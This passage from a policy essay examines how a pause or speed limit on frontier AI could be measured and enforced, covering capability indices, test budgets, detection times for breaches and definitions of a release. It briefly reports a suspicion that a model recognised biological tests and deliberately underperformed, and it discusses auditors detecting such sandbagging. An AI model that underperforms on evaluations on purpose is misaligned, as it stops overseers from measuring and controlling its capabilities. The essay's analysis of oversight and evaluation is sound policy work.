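The number *a* reflects the model's ability, and *b* reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models are well past that range, so this matters less for a limit on them than for a limit on companies further behind. The result still suggests that a doubling may not represent the same increase in difficulty when METR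 adds longer tasks.

Whoever drafts a limit needs a normal doubling time to compare it with, and METR's data give several. Its January 2026 post *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The horizon grows about 17-fold a year if it doubles every 89 days, but less than fourfold if it doubles every 196. A rule to halve the normal pace could therefore require a doubling time of anywhere from 178 to about 392 days, depending on which models the drafter counts.

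The ECI rises in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially, but they may reflect much the same trend. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months, and a limit of 7 points a year allows one about every eight and a half months.

The two measures agree less about changes in speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, while the time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. A rule triggered by a 50% increase in the speed of progress would have taken effect under the ECI but not under the time horizon.

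A more basic problem is that frontier models have outgrown the tasks currently used to measure time horizons. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it could place Claude Mythos Preview only at "at least 16 hours". In June it did not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust either. If a company doubled its model's horizon from 16 to 32 hours, the tester would have no reliable way to tell. METR could add longer tasks, but they are slow and expensive to make. If a task takes a person 160 hours, four human attempts require 640 hours of skilled work, and METR would need many such tasks.

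### Measures that companies run themselves

AI companies have more tests than outsiders do, and can run them on models they haven't released. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, the safety document published with it, includes an in-house version of the ECI called the OECI. In his review of the card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the larger GPT-6.2 Astra scored only slightly above the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on the OECI, although they differed substantially on several other tests. OpenAI nevertheless placed Astra at its "High" level for AI self-improvement, but not Sol. A limit stated in OECI points would have treated the two models almost alike. Mowshowitz also finds too few data points on the OECI chart to tell whether Astra is on the previous trend or above it.

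Anthropic also has its own version. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. This version covers around 300 models, mainly from Epoch AI's public data. Few scores connect the internal tests with the public ones, so nobody can compare Anthropic's numbers directly with those Epoch AI publishes. A 7-point limit could allow different amounts of progress on Anthropic's scale, OpenAI's scale and the public scale.

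Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research its own models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index could serve as an early warning, since research may speed up before a more capable model appears. It is much weaker as a unit for a speed limit. Claude could lead twice as much of the research, but progress might hardly change if a shortage of chips were the bottleneck. A company could also lower its score by assigning a person to "lead" each project on paper while the AI did the same work as before.

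Anthropic also tests for a sustained twofold speed-up in progress that it can attribute to AI. This is closer to what advocates of pacing worry about, but a tester has to establish the normal rate, how long the faster rate must last, and, hardest of all, how much of the increase came from AI. Mowshowitz thinks there is at least some chance that Anthropic's trend line turned up because the company was catching up with OpenAI in capabilities and resources and changing its focus. Epoch AI's table makes that plausible. Anthropic's best score rose at about 23 points a year between November 2025 and June 2026, while the industry's record rose at about 17. The steeper line may reflect a company overtaking its rivals, whether or not AI gave it extra help.

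A threshold at exactly two is also likely to cause disputes over estimates close to it. For example, METR's November estimate for Anthropic was nearly twofold. Whether that counts depends on the margin of error, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to argue that it does not.

### Fixing the test budget

A model's score also depends on how much computation it may use during the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. They gave the models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow, counting both the tokens a model reads and those it writes.

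Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the tester told the model whether each answer was right. In the other, the tester only confirmed that the answer had been saved. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and in the main figures an attempt counts as a success if any answer was correct.

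| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
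| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, probably because testers already use large budgets for them. Even so, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit, as were all ten models that AISI had tested on a set of hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens each.

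Near the middle of the range, a gain of 12 percentage points corresponds to about 2 extra ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and about 6 on one with WeirdML's. A bigger test budget can therefore look like several months of progress on a single benchmark. A company that wanted to appear slow could give last year's model a large test budget and this year's model a small one.

Keeping the budget constant solves that problem, but a small budget may make the gap between an old model and a new one look smaller than it is. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early as the budget grew, while newer ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of capability against test compute, and comparing generations at the same budgets over a wide range. A capability limit therefore has to specify the test budget. A sensible rule would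 set two or three budgets, with the largest well above normal commercial use, and treat exceeding the limit at any of them as a breach.

The rule must also specify whether the tester tells the model if its answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the model received this feedback and 8.3 points when it did not. Scoring only the first or last answer, which McFadyen and colleagues consider arguably closer to real use, lowered the results on most benchmarks. The scaffold (the tools and software around the model) must also stay the same, because changing it can change the score.

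More thinking doesn't always raise a model's score. The Decoder reports that when the testing company Vals.ai ran Claude Opus 5 on a programming benchmark, the score rose from 76.7% at the lowest thinking setting to 89.8% at the third of five, then fell slightly at the top two. A tester who used only the highest setting would have missed the model's best result.

A budget in tokens also gives different results from a budget in money. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, Astra cost $3.26 a task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, mainly because Astra produced fewer tokens. For the same money, Astra could have made twice as many attempts. A token budget is simpler to fix in a contract, but a money budget better reflects what a well-funded user could get from the model.

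### How long a breach takes to show

Suppose the tests and budgets are fixed, and a company is allowed to gain 7 ECI points a year but gains 15. A tester takes one reading at the start and one later, each with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 1.5 points. The 1.5 figure is illustrative and slightly optimistic, since the intervals in Epoch AI's table imply standard errors of about 1.6 to 2 for the models that set records in 2026.

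The tester looks at the difference between the two readings. If their errors are independent, its standard error is

1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points.

With the usual two-sided 5% test, the tester reports a breach when the measured gain exceeds the permitted gain by more than 1.96 × 2.1, or about 4.2 points. The company's true excess grows by 8 points a year, so the tester has an even chance of detecting the breach after 4.2 / 8 of a year, or a little over six months. An 80% chance requires a true excess of about 5.9 points, which takes about nine months.

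| True gain per year (limit: 7) | Standard error of each reading | Even chance of detection | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 1.5 | 2.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 15 points | 1.5 | 6.2 months | 8.9 months |
| 15 points | 2.0 | 8.3 months | 11.9 months |
| 10 points | 1.5 | 16.6 months | 23.8 months |

The last row is the most worrying for an enforcer, because a company that exceeds the limit by 3 points a year has a good chance of going undetected for well over a year. A six-month pause would end long before the tester could detect a breach of that size from the readings. In the main example, the company is about 6 points above its allowed level by the time the tester has an 80% chance of catching it, which is nearly five months of progress at the company's actual pace.

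More frequent readings help only slightly, with five readings evenly spaced over the period reducing the nine months to about eight. A one-sided test, which looks only for gains that are too large, also reduces it to about eight, but raises the risk of accusing a company exactly at the limit from 2.5% to 5%. Capability tests with smaller errors would help more.

The assumption of independent errors could be wrong in either direction. If both models took the same tests, some of the errors would cancel, and the tester could detect a breach sooner. But if the company optimised the second model for those tests, both readings could look precise and still be misleading. Epoch AI's method estimates all models jointly, so a contract could require an interval for the difference between the two models instead of combining their separate intervals.

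Scores also rise in jumps when new models are released. OpenAI's best score rose from 155.1 to 161.7 between December 2025 and April 2026, which would have used up almost a full year's allowance in under five months. A company that did this could still comply by releasing nothing for the next seven months. A drafter who wants steady progress has to add a limit over a shorter period, such as 4 points in any six months, but the errors are then larger relative to the gains.

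### Whether anyone can measure the frontier

Nathan Lambert's objection on ChinaTalk, that nobody can measure the frontier, applies to all of these units, and the conflicting test results for GPT-6.2 Astra are good evidence for it. According to Mowshowitz's review, OpenAI's biological tests suggested very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. In cybersecurity, AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, but the testing firm Irregular saw no improvement over its predecessor. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the biological tests and deliberately underperformed, in which case the scores would understate its ability.

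Outsiders also can't always test the model they want to. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that refuse some requests or pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Evaluators had to choose between rating Fable 5 alone and rating the combination that customers get. They couldn't independently test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. If the frontier is the best model that exists anywhere, a public index is always somewhat behind it.

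The objection applies most strongly to small differences. Nobody can currently say with confidence whether a company is advancing at 7 or 10 points a year. Larger differences are more reliable. When *Frontier Lag* replaced the ECI with the Artificial Analysis index, two of its main findings kept the same direction. A rise of 15 points in a year is far larger than the error in any single reading, and even a sceptic would probably accept that models had improved.

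The AI Futures Project's proposal accepts much of this. Companies would have to comply only with the compute shares, which the government would adjust using something like the ECI as a guide. If a reading were 2 points too high, the company's allowance would be slightly stricter until the next review, and nobody would have to accuse it of a breach.

The group would include private benchmarks, which companies can't see in advance, and might concentrate on risky abilities such as automating AI research. Artificial Analysis has similarly raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over its recent versions. Hidden tests are harder to game, but outsiders can't repeat them, so using them gives up the ECI's main advantage. A government could reduce this problem by having two organisations keep separate hidden sets and compare their results.

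A company would still have a motive to score badly on hidden tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch deliberate underperformance. They could train the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out abilities that were hidden during testing. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to do poorly. Both methods require access to internal models and records that no public index has.

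The group also considered a direct capability limit, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if its ECI score was below a set threshold. It considers this more complicated than its nine-month age rule, which an auditor can check from the date training ended.

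## Deciding which releases count

A limit on a model's age or score only works if everyone agrees which model it applies to and when that model came out. Companies update their products constantly, and they choose the names. Under a simple rule such as "no new frontier model for twelve months", a company could still release a preview, a longer memory, a slower and more careful mode, or version 6.2 of an existing product, and argue each time, sometimes correctly, that this was not a new frontier model.

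| What the company offers | What changes technically | Does capability rise? | Who can see it | Wording that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental or research preview | Usually a new model with a provisional label | Yes, as with a full release | Everyone | "Available to anyone outside the company, under any label" |
| Enterprise-only or trusted-access version | A new model for chosen users, sometimes with fewer refusals | Yes, for those users | The chosen users | "Available to any third party, except solely for testing" |
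| Larger context window | The model can take in more text at once | Unclear | Customers, from the documentation | "Any change to input, output or memory limits" |
| Longer reasoning setting | The model does more computation per answer | Often | Customers who have the setting | "The model at its highest-scoring setting" |
| Added tools or scaffold | The software around the model | Sometimes enormously | Customers, in part | "The model together with all software supplied for it" |
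| Smaller or cheaper model | A different model with a lower cost per answer | Rarely at the top, but users get more work per dollar | Everyone | "Any model above a fixed score, whatever its size or price" |
| Point-version update | Usually further training of an existing model | Usually a little, occasionally a lot | Everyone, if the company announces it | "Any change to the model's weights" |

### Previews and restricted releases

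The best-documented dispute over a preview concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a pause, says Google made the "experimental" version free to anyone on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety tests. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google's head of product for Gemini said in early April that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release, and that the company wanted to collect feedback and improve the model first and would publish a report at the production launch.

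Google published a six-page model card (a document on how a company built and tested a model) three weeks after the release. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller report with the final version. In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter asking Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

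Google may well have done all the tests it said it had. The two sides mainly disagreed about which event started the duty to report. That ambiguity left the public without information for a few weeks in 2025, but under a twelve-month pause a company could exploit it for the whole year by keeping its model "experimental" until the pause ended. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the *GPT-4.5 System Card* with it, so a preview label doesn't have to mean less documentation.

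The lawmakers' definition would have settled the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, but it would miss several of the most important releases of 2026. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the model that was too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit security flaws. A rule based on public access would not count this as a release.

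Google did something similar with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google gave Argon first to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, and planned to give them and its own internal teams a version without the usual restrictions on hacking. ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the program includes more than 650 organisations, which must use phishing-resistant logins and allow only their own security teams to have access. General release followed on 13 October, but only for paying customers; Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that people on Gemini's free tier still had to wait.

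The companies have a good reason for doing this. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, argued that the only safe way to release a model this capable is in phases, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Early testers help Google adjust the safeguards, and defenders can repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Google says Argon found a critical vulnerability that earlier frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. If a pause treated a preview for 20 security teams the same as a launch to a billion people, companies would have less reason to be careful, and the flaw in the hospital software could go unrepaired for a year.

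A restricted release can be an ordinary commercial release to large customers. A drafter could allow access for testing and repair under conditions such as a register of users, a list of permitted purposes and an end date, and count any other access as a release.

Choosing an earlier event as a model's release date does not always make the rule stricter. Suppose the twelve months had begun on 1 October 2026. If a model counts as released when the public can use it, Google would have breached the pause on 13 October by releasing Argon. If it counts as released when anyone outside the company first uses it, Argon's release came the day before the pause began, and Google could have sold it to everyone. A company that expected a pause could give an unfinished model to ten customers the night before and then treat it as an existing model. To prevent this, the rule should exempt only the exact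 version that outsiders were using when the pause began, and should count a large expansion of access as a separate release.

A company can also release one model with different restrictions for different users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. The version for everyone else reviews code for security problems but refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI could later relax those refusals without any more training, which would give ordinary users new abilities. A pause meant to limit what the public can do should therefore count a major loosening of restrictions as a release. If the aim is to slow development, the loosening matters much less,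 because the company already had those abilities.

### Models that a company says are not at the frontier

In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a system card. According to Nolan, OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

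That is a fair description of GPT-4.1's overall ability, but it would be a poor test for a pause. OpenAI was comparing the model with its own best systems, and it released o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1. If a company may compare a new model with an unreleased one, it can make almost any release look modest by holding back a stronger model. The comparison also has to cover particular fields. OpenAI said at the launch that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming, the ability that matters most if the worry is AI that builds AI.

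A fixed threshold avoids both problems. The rule could define a frontier model as any model that scores above the threshold, either overall or in a listed field such as AI research. The threshold would be the best score of any publicly available model on the day the pause began, and it would not change even if the company later built a better model. Companies could then keep selling and updating weaker models without arguing over what counts as "frontier".

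Smaller and cheaper models would mostly stay below such a line. Some of them mainly lower the price. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, roughly the same as the previous version, while Google cut the price of output from $9 to $7.50 per million tokens (Analytics Vidhya's *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here*). Others bring near-frontier ability to people who could not afford it before. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the cheaper model, Sol, scored within half a point of Astra on one programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. A user could run about five attempts with Sol for the price of one with Astra.

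Whether a pause should cover a cheaper model that is no more capable than existing ones depends on the purpose of the pause. If the aim is to prevent a single very capable system from doing something catastrophic, such a model adds little risk. If the concern is automated research, cost matters a great deal, because a company could run five times as many AI researchers for the same money if the model were a fifth of the price. Banning cheaper models would still mostly hurt ordinary customers, so it seems better to leave them out of the definition and compare models at equal budgets in money as well as in tokens. The tests would then show when a cheap model outperforms last year's flagship for the same money.

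### The same model with more time, memory and tools

A drafter might define a new model as a new set of weights, the numbers that training produces. This definition is precise and easy to check, since an auditor can compare digital fingerprints of the old and new weight files. But a company can improve what customers get without changing the weights.

Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it think for longer. OpenAI gave a setting of this kind its own model name, "gpt-5-thinking-pro". Its safety documentation for GPT-5 describes this as the ordinary thinking model run with more parallel computation. In February 2026, Google announced a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think but kept the name. Google's *Release notes* call Deep Think a "specialized reasoning mode" and describe its purpose as pushing "the frontier of intelligence". If a pause identified new models by name, it might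 count OpenAI's setting but not Google's upgrade.

Larger context windows are harder to judge. The context window is the amount of text a model can work with at once, and GPT-6 Astra's holds 1.05 million tokens. With Argon, Google also raised the maximum response length from 64,000 tokens to 1 million. According to Google, Argon can now spend hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task without stopping. The higher limit is plausibly useful for long projects, but Google launched it together with a new model, so nobody can tell how much the limit contributed.

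No measurements published in 2025 or 2026 appear to isolate the effect of a longer context window. The available scores compare whole models, which differ in far more than their context windows. On GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over long texts, Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon's successor, scored 96.2% and GPT-6 Astra 71.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. A longer window may not help much if the model uses it badly, and OpenAI has observed that a fuller window can slightly impair performance. Until someone publishes a measurement of the window's effect alone, a pause could require the company to test the same weights with the old and new limits before it offers the new ones, which would cost the company little.

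The best evidence about releases that leave a model's weights unchanged comes from scaffolds, or harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. Its creator, ARC Prize, scores models on how many levels they complete and how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

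| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

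Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Even with no extra reasoning, it scored 34 points higher in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On the games Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company turned on settings that retained its reasoning and condensed long histories. In this experiment, the gain came from retaining more information rather than from a larger context window. Both set-ups held roughly 175,000 tokens, but the official one discarded the model's reasoning after every move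 and dropped the oldest moves once the window was full.

OpenAI interprets these results differently. Its products already used both settings, so in its view the official harness understated the performance customers were getting. That is reasonable, and it means the 37-point gap doesn't measure how much Astra improved after release. A game that the model has to learn as it plays is also unusually sensitive to memory, so other tests might show a much smaller effect. Still, the result shows how much a company could gain by adding these features to a model that lacked them, and a rule that covers only new weights would let it do so during a pause.

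Before-and-after comparisons are also easy to misread. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the gain under the same conditions was 55 percentage points, not 92. A regulator who made the same mistake could accuse a company of making about two-thirds more progress than it had.

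Other companies can build scaffolds too. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents has an obvious interest in that result. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) mentions that Nvidia reported 100% on the benchmark's public games with its own agent system. If Anthropic were under a pause and an outsider tripled its model's score, finding Anthropic in breach would be unfair. The rule could hold a developer responsible only for software that it supplies, pays for or helps to build. Testers should still measure the model with the best public scaffold, because users have access to it.

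In the 1972 SALT agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit warheads. By the mid-1970s, the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles in its silos with three warheads each, a total of 1,650 warheads, without breaking the agreement. Counting only the weights of an AI model would leave a similar gap, because weights are easy to identify but only partly determine what the system can do.

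The two countries tried to fix this in SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified. Under the treaty, if either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type would count as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever it carried. An equivalent rule for AI would rate a model at the highest score anyone has achieved with it, using any setting and any tools the developer supplies. The developer could then add a new reasoning mode only if the model stayed below the limit with that mode turned on.

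### Point versions and slow accumulation

Companies use point versions, such as 5.1 or 6.2, for updates of very different sizes. OpenAI documented GPT-5.1 in a short addendum to GPT-5's system card, which it said provided updated safety figures. GPT-6.2 Astra got its own full card. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it was the first model OpenAI had released outside the company that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also reported that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work, each at less than a third of the cost. A pause that exempted point versions would have allowed OpenAI to release GPT-6.2 Astra.

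Google's names are no clearer. Argon and Carbon are both called Gemini 4, and an outsider can't tell from the name whether Google trained Carbon from scratch or trained Argon further. Google gave Carbon to a select group of cybersecurity experts about two weeks after Argon's general release. Kavukcuoglu presented Carbon as evidence of how fast Google was advancing the frontier. Mowshowitz thought it looked like a large leap, though almost nobody could try it yet. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports that wider access followed.

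A rule that covers every point version would be too broad. OpenAI adjusted when GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests, after tests showed that people could talk the models out of their safeguards more easily than before. A company needs to make such repairs during a pause, and a rule that covers "any change to the weights" would forbid those that require training. The rule should permit repairs as long as the company shows that the repaired model is no more capable than the original.

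Most updates are small, which creates a different problem because their gains can add up. Suppose a company makes three updates during the twelve months. It adds better tools in month two, worth 2 points on the ECI, offers a longer reasoning setting in month five, worth 1.5 points, and releases a point version in month nine, worth 2.5 points. Together the updates add 6 points, although the company never announces a new model.

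| Month | Update | Gain | Total since the start | Can a tester show the total gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Better tools | 2 points | 2 points | No |
| 5 | Longer reasoning | 1.5 points | 3.5 points | No |
| 9 | Point version | 2.5 points | 6 points | Yes |

The last column is based on the same 1.5-point errors as before, so a tester needs a difference of about 4.2 points to be reasonably sure that a model has improved. None of the three updates reaches that alone, but their total of 6 points does. At the industry's recent pace, 6 points is about five months of progress. A company that made this much progress during a twelve-month pause would have slowed its development without really pausing it.

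### How the EU and California define release and modification

Existing laws already settle some of these questions, and drafters will be tempted to copy their definitions. The EU AI Act regulates a general-purpose model once a company first makes it available on the EU market, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Under that wording, a company would have struggled to argue that a free experimental model did not count. The wording is less clear about a model that a company gives only to its own staff.

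The definition of deployment in California's SB 53 is closer to what a pause would require. A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving access to outside safety testers therefore doesn't count, but giving a bank a preview to use in its daily work does. Argon's Fairwind release probably counts too, because the members were using the model to defend their own networks as well as giving Google feedback. But the primary purpose could be disputed when a customer both uses the model for its own work and helps evaluate it.

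The EU has a firmer number for modifications. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 5e26 operations, that is about 1.7e26. An accountant can apply this test without judging capability, but it would miss much of what matters in a pause. The extra training behind OpenAI's o1 probably fell far below a third, and a new scaffold uses no training compute. A company could also stay under the threshold by splitting the work into three rounds of 20% each, unless the rule adds them up.

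The one-third test also applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. When the original developer keeps training its own, the guidelines treat that training as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. This is sensible in the AI Act, because the developer already has duties for that model and keeps them. In a pause it would create a serious loophole, because a company forbidden to make a "new model" could continue reinforcement learning on its old one for the full twelve months, with any amount of compute. A pause agreement that borrows the EU's definitions would need to replace this one.

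SB 53 applies to the original developer, which must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Each company can therefore choose a test that suits its products, and the public can read it. Under a pause, however, this would let each company decide how much progress it was allowed to make. A drafter could keep the phrase and define it as, for example, a stated gain on agreed tests or a stated amount of further training, whichever comes first.

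### Choosing between the remedies

One remedy is to count a model from its first use outside the team that developed it, rather than from its public launch. This would have caught Mythos Preview and Argon, as well as important use by the company's other staff. For example, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's engineering teams recorded a rise of more than 35% in code submitted by AI agents after they began using Argon.

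The date is easy to check if the company keeps good access logs. It is less clear who belongs to the "team", because someone at a large AI company may test a model in the morning and use it for unrelated work in the afternoon. The company could give the regulator a list of who may use a model before it counts and which tests they may run, and update the list when staff change. The list would also include outside safety testers. This would give companies fairly good legal certainty, but the regulator would have to enforce a boundary that nobody outside the company can see. The rule would be worthless if the list grew to several thousand names.

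A cap on cumulative gain covers every change that raises a score, whatever the company calls it. The tester scores the company's best available model on the day the pause begins, using its best settings and tools, and compares every later version with that first score. In the example, a limit of 3 points per update would allow all three updates, while a total limit of 3 points would block the second. The baseline must stay fixed, because if each update became the baseline for the next, a company could add 2 points every few months indefinitely.

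This remedy makes violations harder to prove. With the same errors, a tester would have to measure a gain of about 7.2 points to prove firmly that a company had exceeded a 3-point limit. The 6-point gain in the example would prove that the model had improved, but not that it had improved by more than 3 points. A company would also not know whether a planned update was legal until someone had tested it. The rule could reduce both problems by requiring approval before release whenever the best estimate exceeds the limit, without treating that estimate as proof of wrongdoing. A wrong estimate would then delay a release by a few weeks, which is much less serious than a false accusation.

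Substantial-modification clauses offer more certainty when they set a compute threshold than when they rely on an undefined adjective. The threshold works best as a backstop to testing. For example, if a company uses more than 5% of a model's original training compute on further training during the pause, totaled across all rounds, the result would count as a new model even if its test scores show no improvement. This would catch models that deliberately underperform on the tests. It would also catch some harmless retraining, so companies would need a way to apply for an exemption.

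The broadest remedy is a general anti-avoidance clause, which tax authorities have used for decades. The United Kingdom's version, in force since 2013, applies to tax arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Officials must ask an independent panel for its opinion before they apply the clause. For a pause, a similar clause might cover any series of changes that gives users the equivalent of a new frontier model, if a main purpose of the changes was to avoid the limit.

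Such a clause can apply to tricks that no drafter has thought of, such as licensing a model to a subsidiary that the pause does not cover. But a company can't know in advance what a panel will find unreasonable, and purpose is hard to prove. The company that improved its tools in month two probably did so because customers asked for better tools. If the clause were applied loosely, ordinary product work would become a legal risk. Advance rulings would help, because a company could describe a planned update in confidence, receive an answer within a fixed time, and rely on it as long as the description was accurate. The regulator would publish its reasoning without the trade secrets, so that other companies could learn what the clause covers.

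For a twelve-month rule, the cumulative cap should probably be the main test, because companies can't avoid it by renaming, splitting or staging their releases. The compute backstop covers models whose scores are unreliable. With both in place, the anti-avoidance clause can be narrow. A workable main clause might read, "During the pause, no developer may let anyone outside its registered development and testing team use any model, in any configuration, that exceeds the developer's starting score by more than three points."

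## Progress that continues inside the company

A clause like that controls who may use a model, but it exempts the registered development team that builds the next one. That team could work with a new model every day of the pause while customers saw nothing new.

A company's released models reflect work it finished months earlier, and Anthropic's record in 2026 shows how much can happen before a release. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, with access to internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own version of the ECI. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own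 development?*. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The two figures are compatible, since the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

### What a company can still do

Unreleased models are useful to a company mainly as research assistants that write code and run experiments. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. A company could keep using its models this way under a ban on releases, or under a ban on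 large training runs if it had finished its run before the ban began.

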